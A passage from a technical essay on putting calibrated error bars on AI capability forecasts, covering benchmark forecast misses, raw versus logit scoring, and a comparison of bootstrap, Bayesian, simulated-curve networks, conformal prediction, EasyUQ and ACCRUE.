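The FrontierMath result is from September 2026, and the LiveCodeBench Pro results are from around the end of 2025. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd gives 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports 33% on one quarter's problems as a lower bound on the final result. The expert median's interval contains only one of these two figures.

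The intervals that have already missed will remain misses unless the results are rescored. Todd's FrontierMath forecast missed by 62 points, or 4.7 widths. If errors followed the Gaussian, one at least that large would occur about three times in a million. Adding this error to the survey's four would raise the shared width from 13.3 to 23 points, or to 30 with the log score.

Todd attributes the miss mainly to a change in the trend. Capabilities had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old and the new. A width learned from one year of survey medians contains no information about that mistake. All four results in the table came in above the forecasts, but they shouldn't count as four independent failures, since they concern two benchmarks and the same acceleration.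 Todd was also writing about how people had underestimated AI, so these forecasts aren't a random sample.

A prediction market provides a check on the size of the width. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* lets traders bet on ranges of scores for the benchmark's hardest problems at the end of 2026. In February, using the middle of each range, the traders' probabilities had a mean of 64% and a standard deviation of about 15 points. By May the mean was 67% and the standard deviation was about 14 points. Both standard deviations are close to the widths of 13.3 and 15.0 fitted to the survey errors. This doesn't show that the fitted widths are calibrated, because they and the traders' widths could both be too narrow.

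An error bar width in percentage points can't be applied to forecasts in other units. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd reports that a model reached three hours in April. An error bar for such a forecast would require a separate record of past errors, preferably measured in doublings of task length.

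### Raw scores or logits

The interval around Cotra's forecast runs from 58% to 102%, but a score can't exceed 100%, so the fit used the wrong scale for scores near the top. On the logit scale, the four survey errors are −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, +1.03 for Cybench, +0.57 for OSWorld and +0.03 for FrontierMath. The shared width that minimizes mean CRPS is then 0.71.

Converted back to scores, the new 90% interval for Cotra's forecast runs from 55% to 93%. The result of 94% is just outside it, so the forecast now counts as a miss instead of a hit, even though the point forecast, the outcome and the past errors have not changed.

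| Forecast and outcome (%) | Error (points) | CRPS (points) | Error (logits) | CRPS (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench 2025, 62 and 82 | 20 | 13.3 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| FrontierMath 2026, 80 and 94 | 14 | 8.5 | 1.37 | 0.98 |

The Cybench forecast was worse on the raw scale, but the FrontierMath forecast was worse on the logit scale, because going from 80% to 94% cuts the failure rate by more than two-thirds.

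The scale can also change which of two forecasters scores better on a single question. Suppose someone had forecast 73% for SWE-bench Verified, with the same width as the survey's forecast of 88%. The survey scores better on the raw scale, with an error of 7.1 points against 7.9, but the 73% forecast scores better on the logit scale, with an error of 0.45 against 0.55. Near the top of the scale, overshooting gives a larger logit error than undershooting by the same number of points.

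Raw scores suit a user who cares how many tasks an agent will finish, since each extra point is worth about the same, while logits suit a forecaster extrapolating a trend. Todd blames part of the underestimate on thinking in points and not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Logits seem the better default for long-range forecasts, although they magnify small measurement errors near 100%. A FrontierMath result two points lower would have fallen inside the interval.

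A forecaster who switches to the log score still has to choose between a Gaussian in points and a Gaussian in logits, because they are different distributions. The forecaster should make that choice before the outcome is known.

### What to report beside the interval

Anyone who publishes an error bar made this way should publish the following with it:

- how and when the point forecasts were made, and how far ahead they looked
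- every past error behind the width, including any left out and why (here, RE-Bench)
- the range of widths from leaving out one error at a time, which was 9.1 to 16.3 points for the survey
- the cost function, the rule for β, and the scale on which the Gaussian sits
- the source and date of each outcome, with any later revision
- how often the intervals have held on forecasts that played no part in the fit

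## Other ways to get error bars, compared

ACCRUE needs a record of past forecast errors, and AI forecasters rarely have a long one. Other methods get error bars from the pilot runs alone, from simulated curves, or from the results of other developers' models. These methods differ in which sources of error they cover and which assumptions must hold beyond the range of the data.

### Bootstrap refits

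A bootstrap refits the curve to a few hundred resampled sets of pilots. The spread of the resulting forecasts shows how much they depend on noise in the pilots and on which pilots the developer happened to train. It needs no data beyond the pilots.

A bootstrap can't detect a curve of the wrong shape, because every refit uses the same shape. *Practical Scaling Laws* provides a clear case. It fitted the Chinchilla law to small networks that classify handwritten digits, holding out roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute. The root-mean-square error on those runs was 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss, a factor of about 1.4. Across 200 refits, the middle 95% of the errors ran from 0.328 to 0.334, so the refits agreed closely on forecasts that were badly wrong. (The law assumes that training uses each example once, and most of these runs repeated their data many times.)

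Readers should also check what a published bootstrap resampled. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resampled its held-out results 10,000 times but kept the fitted laws fixed. Its intervals show how the average error depends on the choice of test configurations but leave out uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws.

Adding a randomly drawn noise term to each refit's forecast would account for noise in the new run. *Practical Scaling Laws* refits from several random starting points, which guards against the optimizer failure that produced the narrow Chinchilla intervals. Neither step accounts for error in the assumed shape of the curve.

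### Bayesian fits of a fixed curve

A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the curve's parameters and the size of the noise. The forecaster uses the pilot results to update the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to parameters that fit those results well. The forecaster then draws many sets of parameters and noise sizes from the posterior, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), computes a forecast from each set, and adds random noise of the size drawn. The resulting distribution covers uncertainty in the parameters and the noise size, as well as the noise in the new run.

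In the example with nine pilots and a known floor, a Bayesian fit with flat priors gives exactly the interval described earlier as correct, with a half-width of 3.2 times the estimated noise.

Priors matter more when the floor is unknown. Estimating the floor from the nine pilots gave a width of 0.037 nats at 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has a prior for the floor with a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, perhaps from an earlier model family, the width falls to about 0.021 nats. All of that improvement comes from the prior, which can barely be tested with the pilots.

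A Bayesian fit also covers only curves in the chosen family, no matter how many parameter sets the forecaster draws. Zhao and Ren point out that a change in the training data or the optimization can change the curve itself.

### A network trained on simulated curves

A forecaster can put a prior on the curve's shape instead of fixing it in advance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with NSL-PFN, the method introduced in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They simulated 1.6 million scaling curves and trained a transformer on the first part of each one to assign high probability to the rest. Given the first points of a real curve, the network returns a predictive distribution for later points in a single pass. The distribution is a histogram with 1,000 bins, so it can be skewed or have several peaks.

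The simulated curves come from three families:

- curves that fall without a break
- curves that keep falling but change shape at one, two or three random places
- curves that fall, rise and fall again

The third family imitates double descent, in which a model's error rises over some range of scale before falling again. Each falling segment follows one of two variants of the power law, and every curve has random noise.

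Lee and colleagues also restricted where the visible part of a simulated curve could end. If the curve only falls, the visible part must reach the last segment, which leaves no break to predict. If the curve rises in the middle, the visible part must reach at least the rise, so the only break that can remain is the turn back down. They reasoned that almost anything could follow a break that comes without warning, and that allowing for such breaks would lead to "excessive uncertainties with poor predictive performances".

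This choice makes the intervals conditional on no such break occurring. If surprise breaks are common, the wide intervals that Lee and colleagues avoided would be the calibrated ones. In one of their own examples, the network is given only the first descent of a double-descent curve and fails to predict the rise that follows. A forecaster who wants to allow for a surprise break has to add it separately, as in the earlier example with a 20% chance of faster progress.

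They tested the method on 72 curves from image classification, 20 from language tasks, 24 from small GPT-style models, 192 from ColPret, a collection of language model results, and 16 with double descent. The comparison included MCMC fits of five fixed curves with Gaussian noise. The next table gives calibration errors for four of those fits and for NSL-PFN. The error is the average squared gap between stated and observed probabilities, so lower is better. The language column combines the language tasks with the GPT-style models.

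| Method | Images | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, MCMC | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.135 | 0.168 |
| Power law with a floor, MCMC | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.110 | 0.239 |
| Power law with an initial plateau, MCMC | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.117 | 0.194 |
| Several joined power laws, MCMC | 0.077 | 0.124 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| NSL-PFN | 0.051 | 0.115 | 0.062 | 0.083 |

NSL-PFN had the lowest error on every dataset except images. On images, the MCMC fit with a plateau had a lower average error, but its error had a standard deviation of 0.053 between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

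The ranking of the methods is more informative than the sizes of these errors, which are harder to interpret. Taken at face value, 0.083 means a typical gap of 29 percentage points between stated and observed probabilities, which would be poor calibration. But if Lee and colleagues calculated the error for each curve and then averaged, much of it could be sampling noise. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has an expected error of 1/6, or 0.167, when checked against a single outcome.

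The gap is much larger in mean log-likelihood, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. On the double-descent curves, the simple power law scored −10.6 and NSL-PFN scored 2.57. Adding a floor to the power law didn't help (−10.8). The power law's point-forecast error was only 3.6 times as large as NSL-PFN's, so most of the gap in log-likelihood must come from overconfidence. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02 scores −10.6 when the outcome is 5.2 standard deviations from its mean. A power law can't follow a curve that turns upwards, and its fitted noise was evidently too small to account for the resulting error.

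Only part of NSL-PFN's advantage comes from modelling breaks. When Lee and colleagues trained the network only on unbroken curves with an initial plateau, it still scored 2.01 on double descent, while the MCMC fit of the same type of curve scored −0.26. Perhaps the network's more flexible output makes it less overconfident when no curve in its prior fits. On the language data, adding rising segments to the prior slightly lowered the score, from 2.82 to 2.77. On ColPret, an older network trained to extrapolate ordinary learning curves scored 2.80, about the same as NSL-PFN's 2.79.

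Lee and colleagues also adjusted the prior by eye until the simulated curves looked like real ones from several fields. If those real curves included the test curves, the results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

### Learning from other models' results

NeuNeu, the network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, learned from real training runs instead of simulated ones. It used 144 open-source runs, covering six model sizes and 24 pretraining datasets. Each run had accuracy curves for 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 curves.

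NeuNeu predicts the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a future accuracy. It is trained with the pinball loss, which penalizes misses above and below the prediction unequally. For the 90th percentile, an outcome 5 points above the prediction adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the loss, while an outcome 5 points below adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The expected loss is lowest when 10% of outcomes fall above the prediction. Averaging the pinball loss over all percentiles and doubling it gives the CRPS, so NeuNeu in effect minimizes a coarse version of that score, without assuming a Gaussian.

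Its nominal 80% intervals contained 77.6% of outcomes in a test that was demanding in some ways. The test included models with up to 12 billion parameters, although no training run exceeded 1 billion, and one model that wasn't a pure transformer. But 77.6% is an overall figure, and coverage could be worse on the largest models. The five quantiles also don't describe the outer 10% on each side, where a safety threshold might lie.

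NeuNeu forecasts the last 80% of a run from the first 20%, so unlike a scaling law fitted to pilots, it can't be used until the expensive run is under way. Its longest forecast covers a fivefold increase in compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. That could help a developer decide whether to stop a run early, but not whether to start one a hundred times larger than any before.

Latent-ability models use finished models' benchmark scores instead. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fitted one to 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They assume that a few hidden skills determine a model's scores, and their fit used four: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. Each family has its own starting level in every skill, and skill grows with model size and training data at rates that all families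 share. The scores follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%.

To build a 95% prediction interval, Cai and colleagues repeatedly draw the shared parameters from their estimated distribution, then the family's skills given the scores of its evaluated members, and then a score from the beta distribution. They take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the sampled scores. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about the shared trend and the family, as well as the scatter of individual scores.

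Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores of large models held out from the fit, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. This is weak evidence of calibration, because 90% and 99% intervals could both contain nearly all the scores, and several of the scores come from the same model. The intervals for GPQA and MUSR were wide. Cai and colleagues attribute interval width mainly to scatter in the scores rather than to estimation error, so adding more models would narrow the intervals only a little.

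The test also didn't extend beyond the frontier, because the data included smaller versions of every held-out model and large models from other families. A forecast for a model larger than any in the data would depend on the shared growth rates continuing. For a new family with no evaluated members, the interval would have to cover the whole range of family skills.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval without assuming a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past errors and the next one were equally likely to occur in any order. If that holds, the next error is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps created by n past errors, counting the open-ended gaps below the smallest and above the largest. With 19 past errors, the interval from the smallest to the largest covers 18 of the 20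 gaps, so it has a 90% chance of containing the next error.

A finite interval needs at least 19 errors to guarantee a probability of 5% or less in each tail. A symmetric 90% interval based on error sizes needs at least nine. The 2025 survey supplied only four benchmark errors, the largest 20 points, so conformal prediction gives an 80% interval of ±20 points but no finite 90% interval. ACCRUE can produce a 90% interval from four errors only because it assumes the shape of the tails.

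The recipe in *Practical Scaling Laws* applies the idea to extrapolation:

1. Sort the runs by compute and fit the curve to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict every run above the cut and record the error in the logarithm of the loss.
3. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat, until it passes 85%.
4. Take the outer quantiles of all the errors, and use them to set the two ends of the interval around the new forecast.

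By this count, 245 runs would give about 920 errors, but they would come from only 147 different runs, and the fits would share most of their data. The effective number of errors is much smaller, and the errors aren't truly exchangeable, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply.

Extrapolation distance causes a bigger problem. The recipe pools errors at all distances, so the interval is the same percentage of the loss however far ahead the forecast is. For example, in the made-up family with five pilots, the no-floor curve had six backtest errors, the largest 0.109 nats. If the errors were exchangeable, ±0.109 would be an 86% interval, but the forecast two orders of magnitude ahead missed by 0.224 nats.

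*Practical Scaling Laws* plotted its intervals for seven large runs held out from a public set of 400. The two best-fitting laws had narrow intervals and forecasts close to the observed losses, while the Chinchilla law had wider intervals and overestimated the losses. The seven runs used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the fitted runs, or 0.2 to 0.7 orders of magnitude more.

A forecaster can weaken the exchangeability assumption by dividing each past error by a width that depends on forecast distance, which ACCRUE could supply. The forecaster then applies conformal prediction to these scaled errors and multiplies the result by the new forecast's width. Only the scaled errors need to be exchangeable. This would correct a wrong tail shape, but it would still fail if the curve bent beyond the data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* suggests a similar combination of conformal prediction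 with its predicted quantiles.

### EasyUQ

*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, meaning that the probability of the outcome exceeding any given threshold must not fall as the forecast rises. EasyUQ finds the set of distributions that has the lowest CRPS on past data among all sets that meet this condition, and the user has nothing to tune.

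The survey's four benchmark forecasts show how EasyUQ works. The forecasts were 40%, 60%, 62% and 88%, and the outcomes were 40.7%, 72.6%, 82% and 80.9%, respectively. For a threshold of 81%, EasyUQ assigns 1 to each outcome at or below it and 0 to each one above, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. The probability of staying at or below the threshold shouldn't rise with the forecast, but the last two values rise from 0 to 1, so EasyUQ replaces both with their average, 0.5. Repeating this at every threshold gives a full distribution for each forecast. For the 88% forecast, the result is a 50% chance each of 80.9% and 82%.

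Four points are too few, but more data wouldn't fix EasyUQ's failure on forecasts of new records. EasyUQ puts probability only on outcomes that have already occurred, so here it would give no chance to any score above 82%. For a forecast outside the range of past forecasts, it reuses the distribution from the nearest end of that range. It would turn Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% into a 100% probability of scoring 40.7%, and the actual result was 94%. Walz and colleagues also describe a smoothed version, which spreads some probability a little past the old outcomes, but not far enough to help here.

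Applying EasyUQ to the sizes of past errors, with extrapolation distance as the input instead of the forecast, would let the error bars include new record values. They still couldn't allow for an error larger than the largest one so far.

EasyUQ suits tasks that repeat often and resolve fairly soon. In a temperature test, Walz and colleagues trained it on 5,114 pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each location. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) fits it separately for every location and lead time, and the equivalent for AI would be a separate archive of past forecasts and outcomes for each extrapolation distance. Published EasyUQ scores may not be achievable in advance. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), for example, fits EasyUQ to the evaluation data itself to measure how good a model's forecasts could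 potentially be.

### A direct comparison with ACCRUE

Bandy and colleagues compared conformal prediction, EasyUQ and their two skewed versions of ACCRUE on the hourly temperature forecasts for Denver's airport, using the same training and test periods for every method.

| Method | Mean CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|
| Forecast with no error bar | 1.154 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.833 |
| ACCRUE, two-piece Gaussian | 0.832 |
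| ACCRUE, asymmetric Laplace | 0.831 |
| EasyUQ | 0.831 |

The four methods differ by 0.3%. Each improves on the bare forecast by about 28%, close to the 29% that the correct width gives when errors are Gaussian. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from having an error bar of roughly the right size, but the comparison did not include a constant-width Gaussian, which could have confirmed this. Only ACCRUE also used dew point, wind speed and pressure, with no clear benefit.

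Bandy and colleagues also report a lower combined loss for the Laplace version (0.750) than for the two-piece Gaussian (0.800). The weight β, inferred from the component scores, was about 0.5 for the Laplace version and 0.8 for the Gaussian. Nearly all of the difference in loss comes from those weights, so CRPS is the better comparison.

The reported reliability scores were 0.669 for the two-piece Gaussian and 0.668 for the Laplace version, but the published formula can't give a score above 1/3. The code probably leaves out two terms that add up to about −0.667. With those terms restored, the scores would be about 0.0025 and 0.0012. These correspond to typical gaps of 5 and 3.5 percentage points between stated and observed probabilities, which is good calibration on new data.

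Walz and colleagues found larger differences between methods when errors were far from Gaussian. For three-day temperature forecasts, a Gaussian with one fixed width had a CRPS of 0.748, against 0.731 for conformal prediction and 0.736 for EasyUQ. For the next day's rainfall at Frankfurt airport, the fixed-width Gaussian scored 1.244 millimetres, conformal prediction 0.886 and EasyUQ 0.732. The forecast with no error bar scored 1.125, which was better than with the Gaussian one. Rainfall can't be negative and is often exactly zero, so a symmetric error bar with the same width every day fits it badly.

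These comparisons favour methods that need a large archive, because the next day's weather usually resembles many days in the record. They are little help in choosing a method for an AI model larger than any before it.

### Matching the method to the situation

For a long extrapolation, the assumption in the last column matters more than a small difference in CRPS.

| Situation | Method | Errors covered | What must hold beyond the data |
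|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots from one family, and a curve shape with good support | Bayesian fit, or bootstrap with noise added | Parameters and run-to-run noise | The curve keeps its shape, and the noise follows the assumed rule |
| A partial curve whose shape is in doubt | Network trained on simulated curves | Also the choice among simulated shapes | The real curve resembles the simulated ones and doesn't break without warning |
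| A run already under way, with many similar runs on record | Network that predicts quantiles | Whatever made the recorded runs vary | The rest of the run develops as the recorded ones did |
| A larger model from a family with smaller evaluated members | Latent-ability model | Shared trend, family differences and score scatter | Skills keep growing at the shared rates |
| At least 19 nearly independent errors at the intended distance | Conformal prediction | Everything that caused the past errors | The next error is exchangeable with the past ones |
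| Errors at several distances, but few at the longest | ACCRUE with a simple width function | Everything that caused the past errors, including steady growth with distance | The width keeps following the fitted function, and the errors stay centred and roughly Gaussian |
| Thousands of past forecasts, with new outcomes inside the old range | EasyUQ | Everything that caused the past errors, with any shape | Higher forecasts still go with higher outcomes, and no outcome sets a record |
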